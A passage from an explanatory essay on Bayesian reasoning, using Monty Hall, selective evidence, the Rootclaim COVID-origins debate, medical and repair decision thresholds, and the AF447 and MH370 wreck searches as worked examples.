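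That is much closer to the figure for copying because the agreement is evidence of copying. Two people who make mistakes independently seldom accuse the same innocent person. After both statements, the probability that one colleague copied the other rises from 0.5 to 0.86.

Witnesses can also share a mistake without talking to each other, for example if both saw a stranger in a coat like the clerk's. Dependence can also strengthen the evidence. If the colleagues were rivals who contradicted each other whenever they could, their agreement could be worth more than 81.

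### How the evidence arrived

In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks door 1. The host opens door 3, reveals a goat, and offers the chance to switch to door 2. Whether the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the car depends on how the host chose which door to open, although many people think they must be.

| Host's rule | Chance of opening door 3 to show a goat, if the car is behind door 1 | The same, if the car is behind door 2 | Probability of door 2 |
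|---|---|---|---|
| Always reveals a goat behind an unpicked door, choosing at random if both have one | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Opens either unpicked door at random, even if it hides the car | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Opens door 3 unless the car is behind it | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Opens a door only if the contestant has picked the car | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The contestant sees the same thing in every row. The first row is the standard version of the problem, in which switching doubles the chance of winning.

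In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2003) explain why crossing out door 3 can give the wrong probabilities in the Monty Hall game. Crossing out a possibility and keeping the ratio of the others is correct only if the message that ruled it out was equally likely under each remaining possibility, a condition statisticians call coarsening at random. In the standard game, this condition cannot hold for every door the host might open. If the player has picked door 1, the host must open door 3 when the car is behind door 2, and door 2 when the car is behind door 3. To meet the condition, he would have to be certain to open both doors when the car is behind door 1, but he opens only one.

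The condition also applies to the neighbour who swore that it didn't rain on the night of the puddle. We kept the odds of pipe to boiler at 3 to 2 by assuming that the neighbour was equally likely to speak up whether the pipe or the boiler had leaked.

People who want to persuade others choose what to show them. Suppose that a test of river water comes back positive 50 per cent of the time if a factory is polluting the river and 30 per cent of the time if it isn't. A campaigner shows us three positive results. If the campaigner ran only three tests, the likelihood ratio in favour of pollution is (0.5/0.3)³, or 4.6. If they ran ten and would have shown us three positives whenever they had at least three, we have learned only that there were at least three, and the ratio is 0.945/0.617, or 1.5. If they ran ten and showed us every positive they had, the other seven were negative, and the ratio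 is 0.44, which is evidence against pollution.

### Patterns picked out after the event

Looking through data for something striking is another kind of selection. The resulting mistake is the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, named after a marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the tightest group of holes. In *Practically-A-Book Review* (Alexander, 2024), the blogger Scott Alexander points out that someone who examines fifty features of a virus should expect to find a one-in-fifty coincidence among them.

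If the features are independent, the chance of finding at least one of the fifty is 0.64, by the same calculation as for Hart's rare events. A hypothesis that predicted one particular feature in advance, with certainty, has a likelihood ratio of 50 if that feature is found. If any of the fifty would have impressed us equally, the ratio is at most 1/0.64, or 1.6. Usually more than one feature would have counted, though it is often hard to say how many.

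### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Saar Wilf founded Rootclaim, a project that applies Bayes' rule to public controversies. He gives the example of a prosecutor who says that an innocent person's DNA would match a sample from the crime scene only one time in a billion. This suggests a likelihood ratio of a billion in favour of guilt. But an innocent suspect's DNA could also match because the laboratory mixed up the samples, somebody framed the suspect, or another person carried one of the suspect's belongings to the scene.

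If errors produce a match for one innocent suspect in 1,000, the likelihood ratio cannot be much more than 1,000, however rare the DNA profile is. In general, if an error with probability e would produce the same evidence under the wrong hypothesis, the ratio is at most 1/e. With 10,000 equally likely culprits, a ratio of a billion would give odds of about 100,000 to 1 for guilt, while a ratio of 1,000 gives odds of about 1 to 10, a probability of 0.09.

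A second laboratory helps to rule out a mix-up in the first, but not a planted sample, because that would fool both laboratories.

Alexander agrees with Wilf's argument but warns against taking it too far. Someone could think of 100 ways in which the sun might fail to rise tomorrow and, out of caution, be only 99 per cent sure that each won't happen. If the 100 are independent, the sun would have only a 37 per cent chance of rising. The cap on confidence has to come from an estimate of how often similar analyses go wrong, such as a laboratory's record of false matches. For a question that nobody has settled before, there may be no such record.

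### A debate about the origin of COVID-19

The first known cases of COVID-19 were in Wuhan, China, in December 2019. One hypothesis is that a natural virus passed to people from an animal (zoonosis), perhaps at the city's Huanan seafood market. The other is that the virus escaped from a laboratory. Rootclaim's analysis favoured a laboratory leak, and Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on it. Peter Miller, a programmer, accepted.

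They debated for about 15 hours on video, and the biotech entrepreneur Yuri Deigin took Wilf's place for the session on genetics. The judges were Will van Treuren, who has a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician with experience in virology. In 2024 both judges decided in favor of Miller and zoonosis.

Miller's main evidence, as Alexander summarises it, was the market. The first five confirmed patients were vendors there, and about half of the first 40 had links to it. Some stalls sold raccoon dogs, which can carry coronaviruses. Only about one in 10,000 of Wuhan's residents worked at the market, so Miller gave a laboratory leak a 1 in 10,000 chance of first showing up there.

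Wilf replied that doctors had looked hardest for patients with a link to the market. The market was also crowded and poorly ventilated, so an infected visitor could have started a cluster there. Later outbreaks in China had begun at seafood markets without an animal source. Miller answered that the authorities only started searching for market links on 30 December, too late to affect the earliest cases, and that contaminated frozen goods had caused the later outbreaks.

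The Wuhan Institute of Virology is one of the world's main centres for bat coronavirus research. Based on population, Wilf put the chance that a natural pandemic would start in Wuhan at 1.5 per cent. Miller put it at 3 per cent, and possibly as high as 10 per cent because the city is a hub of the wildlife trade.

Deigin focused on the furin cleavage site, a short stretch of the virus that helps it infect human airways. None of the virus's known close relatives has one, and the site appears to have arrived in a single insertion of 12 genetic letters. In 2018 the Wuhan institute and American colleagues had applied for a grant to add such sites to bat viruses. Miller replied that the funder had rejected the application, which had assigned the engineering to a laboratory in North Carolina. He also argued that an engineer would have used a standard sequence, and that there was no sign the institute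 had a virus close enough to start from. Deigin thought the institute could have had unpublished samples, and that its researchers might have chosen an unusual site on purpose.

### Six answers from one debate

Both contestants, both judges, Alexander and another viewer, Daniel Filan, each multiplied their likelihood ratios into an overall result. A reader's comment in Alexander's follow-up post, *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* (2024), lists them as powers of ten, which correspond to roughly these odds:

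| Analyst | Role | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Wilf | Argued for a laboratory leak | 500 to 1 for a leak |
| Alexander | Viewer | 16 to 1 for zoonosis |
| Filan | Viewer | 25 to 1 for zoonosis |
| Van Treuren | Judge | 300 to 1 for zoonosis |
| Stansifer | Judge | 1,300 to 1 for zoonosis |
| Miller | Argued for zoonosis | 5 × 10²⁰ to 1 for zoonosis |

Alexander calculates that the six estimates span 23 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He puts the spread at about 7 orders without Miller's estimate and at a factor of 50 among the four neutral analysts, though the figures in the table give about 6 orders and a factor of 80. Even a factor of 50 can change a probability from 0.88 to 0.12.

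The 23 orders of magnitude exaggerate the disagreement. During the debate, Wilf mentioned odds of 700 million to 1 in favour of a leak, to show what the evidence would imply without any allowance for human error. Miller responded with a deliberately absurd calculation of his own. Wilf later asked Alexander to use Rootclaim's adjusted figures, and Miller didn't ask for any change. Alexander apologised for making Miller look unreasonable.

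Miller's calculation multiplied about twenty separate improbabilities, which is valid only if they are independent. In Alexander's example, there might be a 1 in 10 chance that engineers would choose the unusual core of this furin site, and a 1 in 20 chance that they would add the unusual extra letter in front. Multiplying these gives 1 in 200, but engineers who had chosen one oddity might be more inclined to choose another. If those who chose the unusual core would also add the extra letter half the time, the combined probability is 1 in 20.

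Wilf also complained that the judges had compared adjusted and unadjusted numbers. He said he could have claimed that the furin site had a one in a million chance of evolving naturally, but had used a ratio of only 20 to allow for error. Miller's 1 in 10,000 for the market had no such allowance. This is a fair criticism of any total that combines the two kinds of number, though both judges used their calculations to supplement their written reasoning. Stansifer doubted that the calculation was appropriate, and van Treuren thought that Bayesian methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity".

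Wilf (2024), in *COVID origins debate*, replied to Alexander that the case for zoonosis rests entirely on the market. If the market evidence is negligible, the rest of Alexander's figures give a 94 per cent probability of a leak. Wilf argued that Miller's 1 in 10,000 is at best the chance that a leaked virus would first appear at this market, not a likelihood ratio. In the SARS outbreak that began in 2002, the virus had mostly reached people through restaurants and others who handled wild animals. Wilf therefore gave a natural pandemic less than a 3 per cent chance of first appearing at this market, and a leak at least a 1 per cent chance, so the ratio in favour of zoonosis is less than 3. With Miller's figure for a leak, the ratio could be as high as 300, and it would reach 10,000 only if a natural pandemic were certain to first appear there.

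Wilf is right that both likelihoods matter, but this doesn't establish their values. Alexander objected that, in papers from 2004 and 2006, scientists had named such markets as likely sources of new viruses. He also thought imported food and migrant workers explained the later market outbreaks well. In *Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, the physicist Michael Weissman says it is Alexander who got the Bayesian argument wrong.

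Wilf also pointed out that if there is 10,000 to 1 evidence for each hypothesis, then something with a 1 in 10,000 chance has happened whichever is true. It may be more likely that somebody made a mistake in the analysis. Alexander lowered some of his own ratios in response.

Alexander suggested that Wilf train five people in Rootclaim's method and see whether they reach similar answers working separately. Wilf doubted that this would convince a wide audience. The test would still be useful, because agreement would show that the method constrains its users' answers. However, all five could share mistakes they learned from Wilf.

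### Hypotheses that contain several stories

"The virus came from an animal" is a composite hypothesis, meaning that it covers several detailed stories, each with its own likelihood. The animal might have been a raccoon dog at the market, a bamboo rat at a restaurant or something on a farm. A laboratory leak is also a composite hypothesis, since the virus might have been engineered or collected unmodified from a cave. As with the catch-all, the likelihood of a composite hypothesis is a weighted average of the likelihoods of its stories.

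In *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19* (Levin, 2025), the economist Andrew Levin compares the leak of an engineered virus with infection from an animal. He starts from even odds and multiplies them by four ratios, calculating each by taking the earlier findings as given, as the rule for dependent evidence requires.

The first ratio compares how likely the pandemic was to start in China under a leak and under zoonosis. Levin puts the chance at 43.6 per cent under a leak, based on published research and national income as a stand-in for laboratory safety. Under zoonosis he puts it at 19.4 per cent, based on how many people live within range of the relevant bats. The ratio is about 2.3. The second ratio is for the pandemic starting in Wuhan, given that it started in China. Wuhan did about 20 per cent of the country's research on bat coronaviruses but has about 1 per cent of its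 population, so the ratio is 20.

The third ratio, 27, comes from where the early patients with no known link to the market lived. The fourth, 12, comes from the timing and location of vendors' cases inside the market. None of the vendors who fell ill by 20 December worked at a stall selling wild mammals. The product is about 14,900 to 1 in favour of a leak. According to *Three Bayesian estimates*, Levin gave odds of 100 million to 1 in a talk with the same title.

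Changing one input can make a large difference. With Miller's upper figure of 10 per cent for Wuhan instead of 1 per cent, the second ratio falls from 20 to 2 and the total to about 1,500 to 1. Possible error matters even more. Suppose a reader starts at even odds and, after seeing everything, thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that Levin's analysis is worthless. The probability of a leak is 0.95 × 0.9999 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.975, which gives odds of only 39 to 1. Miller's odds of 5 × 10²⁰ to 1 for zoonosis would also shrink to 39 to 1 with the same allowance.

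The third ratio involves a composite hypothesis, because zoonosis can be modelled in more than one way. Levin divided central Wuhan into squares of about one square kilometre and modelled where new cases would appear in each five-day period. The ratio of 27 compares the leak model with a zoonosis model in which cases depend partly on population density. Against a zoonosis model without population density, the ratio is 560 million. If these were the only two versions of zoonosis and were equally probable, the ratio against zoonosis as a whole would be about 54, because the version that fits badly adds almost nothing to the average likelihood. Refuting one version of a hypothesis can therefore count little against the whole if a version that fits better has a reasonable share of the probability.

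Levin's leak model also has a term for living on the southeast bank of the Yangtze, where several of the laboratories were. Levin remarks that the cases there stand out on the map. If Levin added the term because of the map, the ratio overstates the support for the model, since the term was chosen to fit a pattern already seen in the cases.

Composite hypotheses also make separate findings dependent. Suppose a hypothesis has two equally probable versions. One gives the first finding a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and the other does the reverse. Each finding has an average probability of 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives 0.25, but the probability of both findings is 0.09 under either version. An advocate who uses whichever version best fits each finding will therefore make the hypothesis look better supported than it is. A reader's comment on Gelman's *Controversy over different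 estimates of covid origins probabilities* (2025) makes a similar point. It puts the likelihood ratio for the pandemic starting in Wuhan at roughly 100 against zoonosis in general but 1,000 against an origin in the wildlife market trade, because Wuhan had so little of that trade. Someone who relies on the market story to explain the early cases has to use the larger ratio.

### What counts as the data

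The statistician Andrew Gelman raised the issue of composite hypotheses in a February 2025 blog post, *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis*. Asked about Levin's paper, he said he didn't know whether it was right. He thought the likelihoods were harder to deal with than the priors, because the hypotheses are not clearly specified and somebody has to select what to treat as data. He presented this as a general difficulty, not a criticism of Levin in particular.

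Weissman agreed in the comments about composite hypotheses. His own analysis, which favours a leak, separates the market from other natural origins, and engineered viruses from unmodified ones. Certain enzymes that laboratories use would cut the virus's genome in a pattern found in about one in 600 natural coronaviruses. Weissman said he left this out at first, then included it after drafts of the 2018 grant application came to light with plans that he thinks match. If they do match, they are a good answer to the sharpshooter objection, because they were written before the pandemic. Another commenter quoted the virologist Ralph Baric's testimony to Congress that many bat viruses have the same cutting sites and that he would have spaced them differently.

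Selection also affects the evidence from the market. Chinese investigators took nearly 700 swabs from 135 of its 678 shops and said they had prioritised shops with wildlife or early cases. Levin notes that 77 of the swabs came from two wildlife shops. If every swab had a 4 per cent chance of testing positive, a shop with 38 swabs would have a 79 per cent chance of at least one positive, compared with 8 per cent for a shop with two. A map of positive shops is therefore misleading unless it also shows how many swabs were taken from each. But the number of swabs doesn't fully explain the positives in the two wildlife shops, since 12 per cent of their swabs were positive, compared with 4 per cent of the rest.

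Weissman (2026) disputes a 2022 paper that used the locations of cases and samples to place the first human infections at the market. One theme is collider stratification bias, which is explaining away caused by selection. Suppose that doctors found patients either because they had been to the market or because they lived near it. The patients with no link to the market would then tend to live closer to it than those with a link, even if the virus had started elsewhere. Alexander, answering an earlier version of Weissman's argument, suggested that vendors infected people in nearby restaurants, while some customers came from far away. That would produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

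Official assessments have also differed. The World Health Organization's 2025 report, as Gelman quotes it, calls zoonosis the best supported hypothesis on the available data but says the origin remains inconclusive until more information arrives. The report adds that the French National Academy of Medicine reached no firm conclusion in April 2025. The US Central Intelligence Agency judged in January 2025, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely. Levin points out that intelligence agencies rely partly on confidential sources, so outsiders cannot check how they selected their evidence or whether their sources are independent.

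## Acting and investigating before the cause is known

The owner whose burglar alarm has gone off must decide whether to call the police before anyone knows what set it off. Suppose that a call costs 50 whether or not there is a burglar, and saves 2,000 if there is one. If p is the probability of a burglary, a call saves 2,000 × p on average. It is worth making when that is more than 50, which means whenever p is above 50/2,000, or 0.025. In general,

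action threshold = cost of acting / benefit of acting if the cause is present

With the alarm alone, the probability of a burglary was 0.565, so a call would save 1,131 on average. News of an earthquake lowers the probability to 0.030, but a call would still save about 61 on average, which is more than it costs. The owner should therefore call in both cases, even though after the news there is a 97 per cent chance that no burglary took place. An owner who heard the news and acted on the most probable explanation would not call, and would be about 11 worse off on average.

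The same reasoning extends to any number of causes and actions. For each action, we multiply its loss under each cause by that cause's probability and add up the results. We then choose the action with the lowest total, which *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* calls the Bayes action.

### What information is worth

The news of the earthquake makes a burglary far less probable, but it is worth nothing to an owner deciding whether to make a call that costs 50. The owner would call without any news, and would still call if the radio reported an earthquake or ruled one out. Information can improve a decision only if something we might learn would change what we do.

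Suppose a call costs 100, which raises the threshold to 0.05. Without the radio, the owner still calls. After news of an earthquake, a call would save 61 and cost 100, so not calling saves the owner 39. Given the alarm, the chance that the radio will report an earthquake is 0.385. Listening before deciding is therefore worth 0.385 × 39, or about 15.

A camera that showed for certain whether a burglar was in the house would be worth more. It would save the cost of a call in the 43 per cent of cases without a burglary, so it would be worth 43 if a call costs 100 and 22 if a call costs 50. An owner whose call costs 50 could therefore sensibly ignore the radio but still pay to check the camera.

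Information is worth most when the options are closest in expected value without it. If the only available response cost 1,131, perhaps because the owner had to hire guards, responding and doing nothing would be equally good given only the alarm. The news about earthquakes would then be worth about 412.

These figures apply only if the information is free and arrives at once. The mathematician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never makes a decision worse on average for someone who updates and chooses in this way, but waiting for evidence is rarely free. If a ten-minute delay reduced the benefit of catching a burglar from 2,000 to 1,900, the owner would lose 57 on average, which is more than the 15 the news is worth when a call costs 100.

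### Treating and testing patients

The physicians Pauker and Kassirer introduced the action threshold to medicine in 1975. In their version, B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. Treatment is better on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, so the threshold is

H / (H + B)

This rule is equivalent to cost divided by benefit. A needless call to the police has a harm of 50, and a call that catches a burglar has a net benefit of 2,000 − 50, or 1,950. The threshold is 50/(50 + 1,950), again 0.025.

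Thresholds vary widely between diseases. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* gives the example of malaria, which can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it isn't very probable. They want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. The threshold can also differ between two patients with the same suspected disease. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that withholding treatment does more harm when the patient is severely ill. It also reports that, despite several attempts, researchers have not agreed on the best way to measure thresholds. This disagreement matters less when the probability is far from any plausible threshold. If the probability of a burglary is 0.565, for example, the owner doesn't need to know whether a call costs 50 or 500.

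Pauker and Kassirer later added two thresholds for testing, which *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* derives from the treatment threshold and the accuracy of the test. Suppose treatment is worthwhile above a probability of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. A test detects 90 per cent of cases and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of people without the disease, so a positive result multiplies the odds by 9 and a negative one divides them by 9. If a patient's probability starts below 0.012 (odds of 1 to 81), it will stay below the treatment threshold even after a positive result, and if it starts above 0.5, it will stay above the threshold even after a negative one. The test can therefore change the treatment only for patients between 0.012 and 0.5, and the range is narrower if the test is expensive or risky.

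A test can affect decisions other than treatment. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* uses a broader idea of a decision threshold, which also covers referring a patient elsewhere or telling someone that they have an untreatable disease. People may also want to know the cause of an event even if it won't change what they do. The calculation can include the value of knowing, but somebody has to decide how large that value is.

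### What to check first

The householder with the puddle must decide what to repair first. After the low gauge reading, the probabilities were 0.46 for a pipe, 0.31 for the boiler and 0.23 for rain. Suppose repairing the pipe costs 150, the boiler 60 and the wall 100, and the householder can tell after each repair whether it worked. It is better to start with the boiler, even though the pipe is the more probable cause.

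Comparing two consecutive repairs shows why. Doing the boiler first avoids the pipe repair whenever the boiler was at fault, which saves an average of 0.31 × 150, or about 46. Doing the pipe first avoids the boiler repair whenever the pipe was at fault, which saves an average of 0.46 × 60, or about 28. In general, the repair with the highest ratio of probability to cost should come first. The order boiler, pipe, wall costs 187 on average, while pipe, boiler, wall costs 205.

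Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse found an efficient method of this kind in 1994. According to *Integrating Learning from Examples into the Search for Diagnostic Policies* (2011), it gives the best plan when exactly one component is broken and the only available actions are repairs. When observations are also possible, the method compares the best plan that uses only repairs with the best plan that makes one observation first. Suppose a damp meter would show for certain whether rain had come through the wall. It would reduce the householder's average bill from 187 to 138, so it is worth using if it costs less than 48. Because the method looks only one observation ahead, it can miss a pair of tests that would change the plan only if both were done.

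### Changing something to see what happens

Some causes are impossible to tell apart by observation. Suppose the lights flicker whenever the boiler starts. The boiler may draw enough current to make them flicker, or dips in the mains supply may both make the lights flicker and restart the boiler. If both explanations predict the same pattern of flickers and starts, every new record has a likelihood ratio of 1, and even a year of notes would not change the odds.

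The householder can learn more by switching the boiler on by hand. If the boiler causes the flickering, the lights will flicker with a probability of perhaps 0.9. If dips in the mains cause both, a flicker at that moment would be a coincidence, with a probability of perhaps 0.05. If the two explanations start at even odds, a flicker would raise the probability that the boiler is responsible to 0.95, and steady lights would lower it to 0.10.

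The test works because starting the boiler by hand replaces whatever normally starts it. In a causal diagram, an intervention removes the arrows that lead into the variable it sets. Here, a dip in the mains can't have started the boiler, so it can't be a common cause of the start and the flicker.

The test would be misleading if the householder tended to switch the boiler on just after the lights had dimmed, because the mains supply would then affect when the boiler was switched on. Tossing a coin to decide when to switch it on would solve this. Medical researchers assign treatments at random for the same reason.

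*Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (2013) describes a computer system that chooses between repairing a component, observing a device as it is, and changing the device's settings before observing it. To predict what will happen after a change, the system assumes that some things stay the same. For example, a wire that was loose before somebody pressed the switch is still loose afterwards, so earlier evidence about the wire still applies.

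A repair is also an intervention, and its result is evidence about the cause. But if the cellar stays dry after the householder replaces a pipe, that doesn't prove the pipe was the cause, because the rain may have stopped.

### The search for Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Finding the wreckage took almost two years. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014), Stone, Keller and colleagues describe the calculation they made for the French air accident investigation bureau (BEA) for the last phase of the search.

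The aircraft had been sending its position by satellite every ten minutes. Its final message came about four minutes after its last known position, so the BEA concluded that it had crashed within 40 nautical miles (74 kilometres) of that position. That circle covers more than 17,000 square kilometres, much of it over rugged seabed.

Several searches failed. Aircraft and ships found no debris for almost six days. Two ships then towed underwater microphones for a month, mainly along the planned route, to listen for the beacons on the two flight recorders. In August 2009 a ship scanned an area further south with sonar. Oceanographers then calculated where the bodies and debris had drifted from, and recommended searching a rectangle to the north-west, which they gave a 95 per cent chance of containing the wreck. Sonar teams scanned the rectangle and areas to its south and west in 2010 and found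 nothing.

In July 2010 the BEA asked Stone and colleagues to combine all the evidence into a map of probabilities. They began with three scenarios:

- With a weight of 0.35, the wreck was equally likely to be anywhere in the circle.
- With a weight of 0.35, it was probably close to the last known position. In nine earlier accidents in which a crew lost control at cruising height, every aircraft had come down within 20 nautical miles of where the emergency began.
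- With a weight of 0.30, it was where the recovered bodies appeared to have drifted from. This scenario got the lowest weight because the ocean currents were so uncertain.

The team chose the weights subjectively, after talking to analysts at the BEA. Stone and colleagues later concluded that they should have treated the drift calculation as a likelihood rather than as a separate scenario. The bodies drifted from the crash site whichever of the other two scenarios was right, so the drift is evidence about both. Suppose that the other scenarios make two places equally probable, and that the observed drift is three times as likely from the first place as from the second. Bayes' rule gives the first place a probability of 0.75. Averaging the scenarios, with a weight of 0.7 on the other two together and 0.3 on the drift, gives it only 0.575.

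To make the calculation manageable, the team represented the prior by 75,000 points in the circle, each with the same weight. After every failed search, they updated each point's weight by Bayes' rule:

new weight = old weight × (1 − d) / total

Here d is the probability that the search would have found the wreck if the wreck had been at that point, and the total is the sum of old weight × (1 − d) over all the points. A failed search therefore lowers the probability of the places it covered well and raises the probability of the rest.

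The team thought competent searchers were so unlikely to have missed all the debris for six days that they assigned a probability of 0.7 to the air search having been ineffective for some unknown reason. Even a place that aircraft had covered perfectly therefore kept at least 70 per cent of its weight before the team rescaled the weights to sum to 1.

The team estimated that each beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving the crash, and that the microphones had a 0.9 chance of picking up a working beacon within 1,730 metres. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of hearing at least one was 0.92. If they were so close together that they would survive or fail together, it was 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. The team gave the independent case a weight of 0.25 and the other 0.75, for an overall chance of 0.77.

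They used a detection probability of 0.9 for the sonar searches, a cap they chose because manufacturers' and operators' estimates had proved optimistic in the past.

The resulting map allowed for the possibility that the beacons had failed, but the team still had doubts about them, so they made a second map that assumed both were dead. This removed the month of listening from the calculation. The second map gave a high probability to an area near the centre of the circle, where the microphones had passed but no one had used sonar.

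The final search began there on 25 March 2011, using three underwater robots with sonar. On 3 April, after about a week of searching, photographs confirmed that the robots had found the wreck. According to BEA's *Sea Search Operations* (2012), it lay about 3,900 metres down, some 6.5 nautical miles from the last known position. Choosing a good search area can save a lot of money. The failed sonar search of 2010 cost €12 million, and the successful one about €4 million.

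### How much credit the method deserves

Stone and colleagues say that failing to use a Bayesian approach in 2010 delayed the discovery by up to a year. The statistician Alan Welsh gives more credit to the people than to the method. In *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (Welsh, 2014), he points out that Bayesian analysis accounts only for the uncertainties that somebody decides to include. If the team had believed that the month of listening ruled out the centre of the circle, and built this into the prior, they would not have found the wreck.

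Welsh also asked whether a Bayesian analysis of the drift would have led to the same rectangle as the oceanographers' method. Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, answered that his team had used the oceanographers' best estimate of the currents but added its uncertainties. The resulting probability distribution spread over a huge area of ocean, and the part inside the circle gave the rectangle a very low probability. This is good evidence that the rectangle was far too precise, but recognising that ocean currents are uncertain doesn't require Bayes' rule.

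Ships that started at the last known position and scanned outwards with sonar would also have found the wreck quickly, because a circle with a radius of 6.5 nautical miles around that position covers less than 3 per cent of the original search area. It was harder to realise that an area where the microphones had detected nothing still needed searching.

### Working out the location and the beacons together

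Stone and colleagues admit that calculating the probabilities of the wreck's location and of beacon failure jointly would have dealt with their doubts better than making a second map. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works.

Suppose the wreck has a 0.6 prior probability of being in the area where ships listened for the beacons. The beacons are dead with probability 0.2, wherever the wreck is. If they are working and the wreck is in the area, the ships hear them with probability 0.9. Silence therefore has a probability of 0.1 if working beacons are in the area, and is certain in the other three combinations of location and beacon state.

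| Wreck | Beacons | Prior | After silence | After sonar fails elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the area | Dead | 0.12 | 0.211 | 0.577 |
| In the area | Working | 0.48 | 0.085 | 0.231 |
| Elsewhere | Dead | 0.08 | 0.141 | 0.038 |
| Elsewhere | Working | 0.32 | 0.563 | 0.154 |

The silence lowers the probability that the wreck is in the area from 0.6 to 0.30, and raises the probability that the beacons are dead from 0.2 to 0.35. Suppose that a sonar search then covers everywhere else, with a 0.9 chance of finding the wreck if it is there, and fails. The probabilities of the two "elsewhere" rows fall by a factor of ten before we rescale all four. The probability that the wreck is in the area rises to 0.81. The probability that the beacons are dead also rises, to 0.62, although the sonar search did not test them, because the other main explanation for the silence, that the wreck is elsewhere,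 is now much less likely.

These figures also help to decide where to search. After the silence, a sonar search elsewhere has a 0.63 chance of success, compared with 0.27 for one in the area. If the two cost the same, searching elsewhere first makes sense. If that fails, a search of the area has a 0.73 chance, compared with 0.17 for searching elsewhere again.

With separate maps, somebody has to decide how far to trust each one. A map drawn on the assumption that the beacons worked would give the area a probability of 0.13 after the silence and 0.60 after the failed sonar search. A map drawn on the assumption that they were dead would give 0.60 and then 0.94. The joint calculation averages the two, using weights determined by the evidence.

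In this example, using an overall chance of 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, of hearing the beacons gives the same probabilities for the area. This shortcut fails if the ships pass over the area twice, because dead beacons are silent both times, so the second silence is weaker evidence than the first. After two silent passes, the joint calculation gives the area a probability of 0.24, while applying 0.72 twice gives 0.11.

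Something similar may have affected the real search. Stone and colleagues multiplied a point's weight by 0.23 for each path that came within range of it. The BEA later calculated that a microphone had passed about 2,350 metres from the surviving beacon on one day and 2,000 metres from it on the next, close enough in theory for an operator to hear it. If both passes counted, the wreck's true position kept 5 per cent of its weight. If the team had assumed that a beacon dead on one pass was also dead on the other, the position would have kept about 17 per cent.

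The joint calculation would also have told the BEA how suspicious to be of the beacons. The team's survival figures imply a prior of 0.16 that both were dead. In *Search Analysis for the Underwater Wreckage of Air France Flight 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2019), they put the chance that the underwater searches would have succeeded at 0.58 overall, but at only 0.29 if both beacons were dead. The chances of failure were therefore 0.42 and 0.71, and Bayes' rule gives

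0.16 × 0.71 / 0.42 = 0.27

So the failed searches should have raised the probability that both beacons were dead to roughly 0.27.

The probability that the beacons had failed rose much further when searchers found the wreck where the microphones had passed, but it's still uncertain what went wrong. Searchers recovered only one beacon. It gave no signal when connected to a charged battery, which Stone and colleagues take as a sign that the crash had damaged it. The BEA calls the test inconclusive because nobody could tell two years later what state the beacon had been in just after the crash. Nobody recorded the raw sound from the microphones, so it is impossible to check whether the operators missed a faint signal.

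### The search for MH370

Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared on 8 March 2014 on its way from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing, with 239 people on board. Searchers have used the same kind of reasoning as for Air France 447, but with much less evidence. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) led the underwater search until 2017. According to the ATSB's *The Operational Search for MH370* (2017), the last definite position came six hours before the flight ended, compared with about five minutes for Air France 447.

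After that, the aircraft only exchanged brief automatic signals with a satellite. Each exchange showed roughly how far the aircraft was from the satellite, which placed it somewhere on a long arc across the Earth's surface. The last arc runs through the southern Indian Ocean. Analysts estimated where along this arc the flight ended by combining the signals with models of how the aircraft might have flown.

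Their calculation treated both the location and the autopilot setting as unknown. According to the ATSB's *MH370* (2016), the analysts first gave five settings equal probability. The satellite data favoured two of them, which generally led to the southern end of the search area. When sonar found nothing there, the probability shifted towards the other three settings, which led further north. The autopilot setting had the same role as the beacons in the Air France example, since a failed search for the wreck was also evidence about how the aircraft had been flying.

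Before starting work, each sonar vessel had to show that it could find test objects on the seabed, so estimates of the chance of detection did not rest on judgement alone. The ATSB was more than 95 per cent confident overall that the wreck was not in the main area. Debris had washed up in Africa and on islands in the western Indian Ocean but not in Australia, and drift models suggested a crash near 35 degrees south. In 2016 experts recommended searching a further 25,000 square kilometres, and said this would exhaust the promising areas.

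Australia, China and Malaysia suspended the search in January 2017, after covering more than 120,000 square kilometres. The company Ocean Infinity searched in 2018 and also failed. In 2025 it began scanning a new 15,000-square-kilometre site. It had covered about half of the site in 28 days of work when it stopped on 23 January 2026, again having found nothing, according to Michigan Public's *12 years on, renewed hunt for missing Malaysia Airlines flight comes up empty* (2026).

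Each failed search makes it more probable that the wreck is in the unsearched part of a site, but less probable that it is in the site at all. Suppose that the new site had a 0.5 chance of containing the wreck, spread evenly, and that sonar would find it with probability 0.9. Searching half the site without success raises the probability of the other half from 0.25 to 0.32, but lowers the probability of the whole site from 0.5 to 0.35. If searching the other half also fails, the site's probability falls to 0.09. The wreck would then most likely be somewhere else, and the analysts would have more reason to doubt the assumptions that led them to the site. In the Air France search, by contrast, the last known position gave a solid reason to rule out everything beyond 40 nautical miles.

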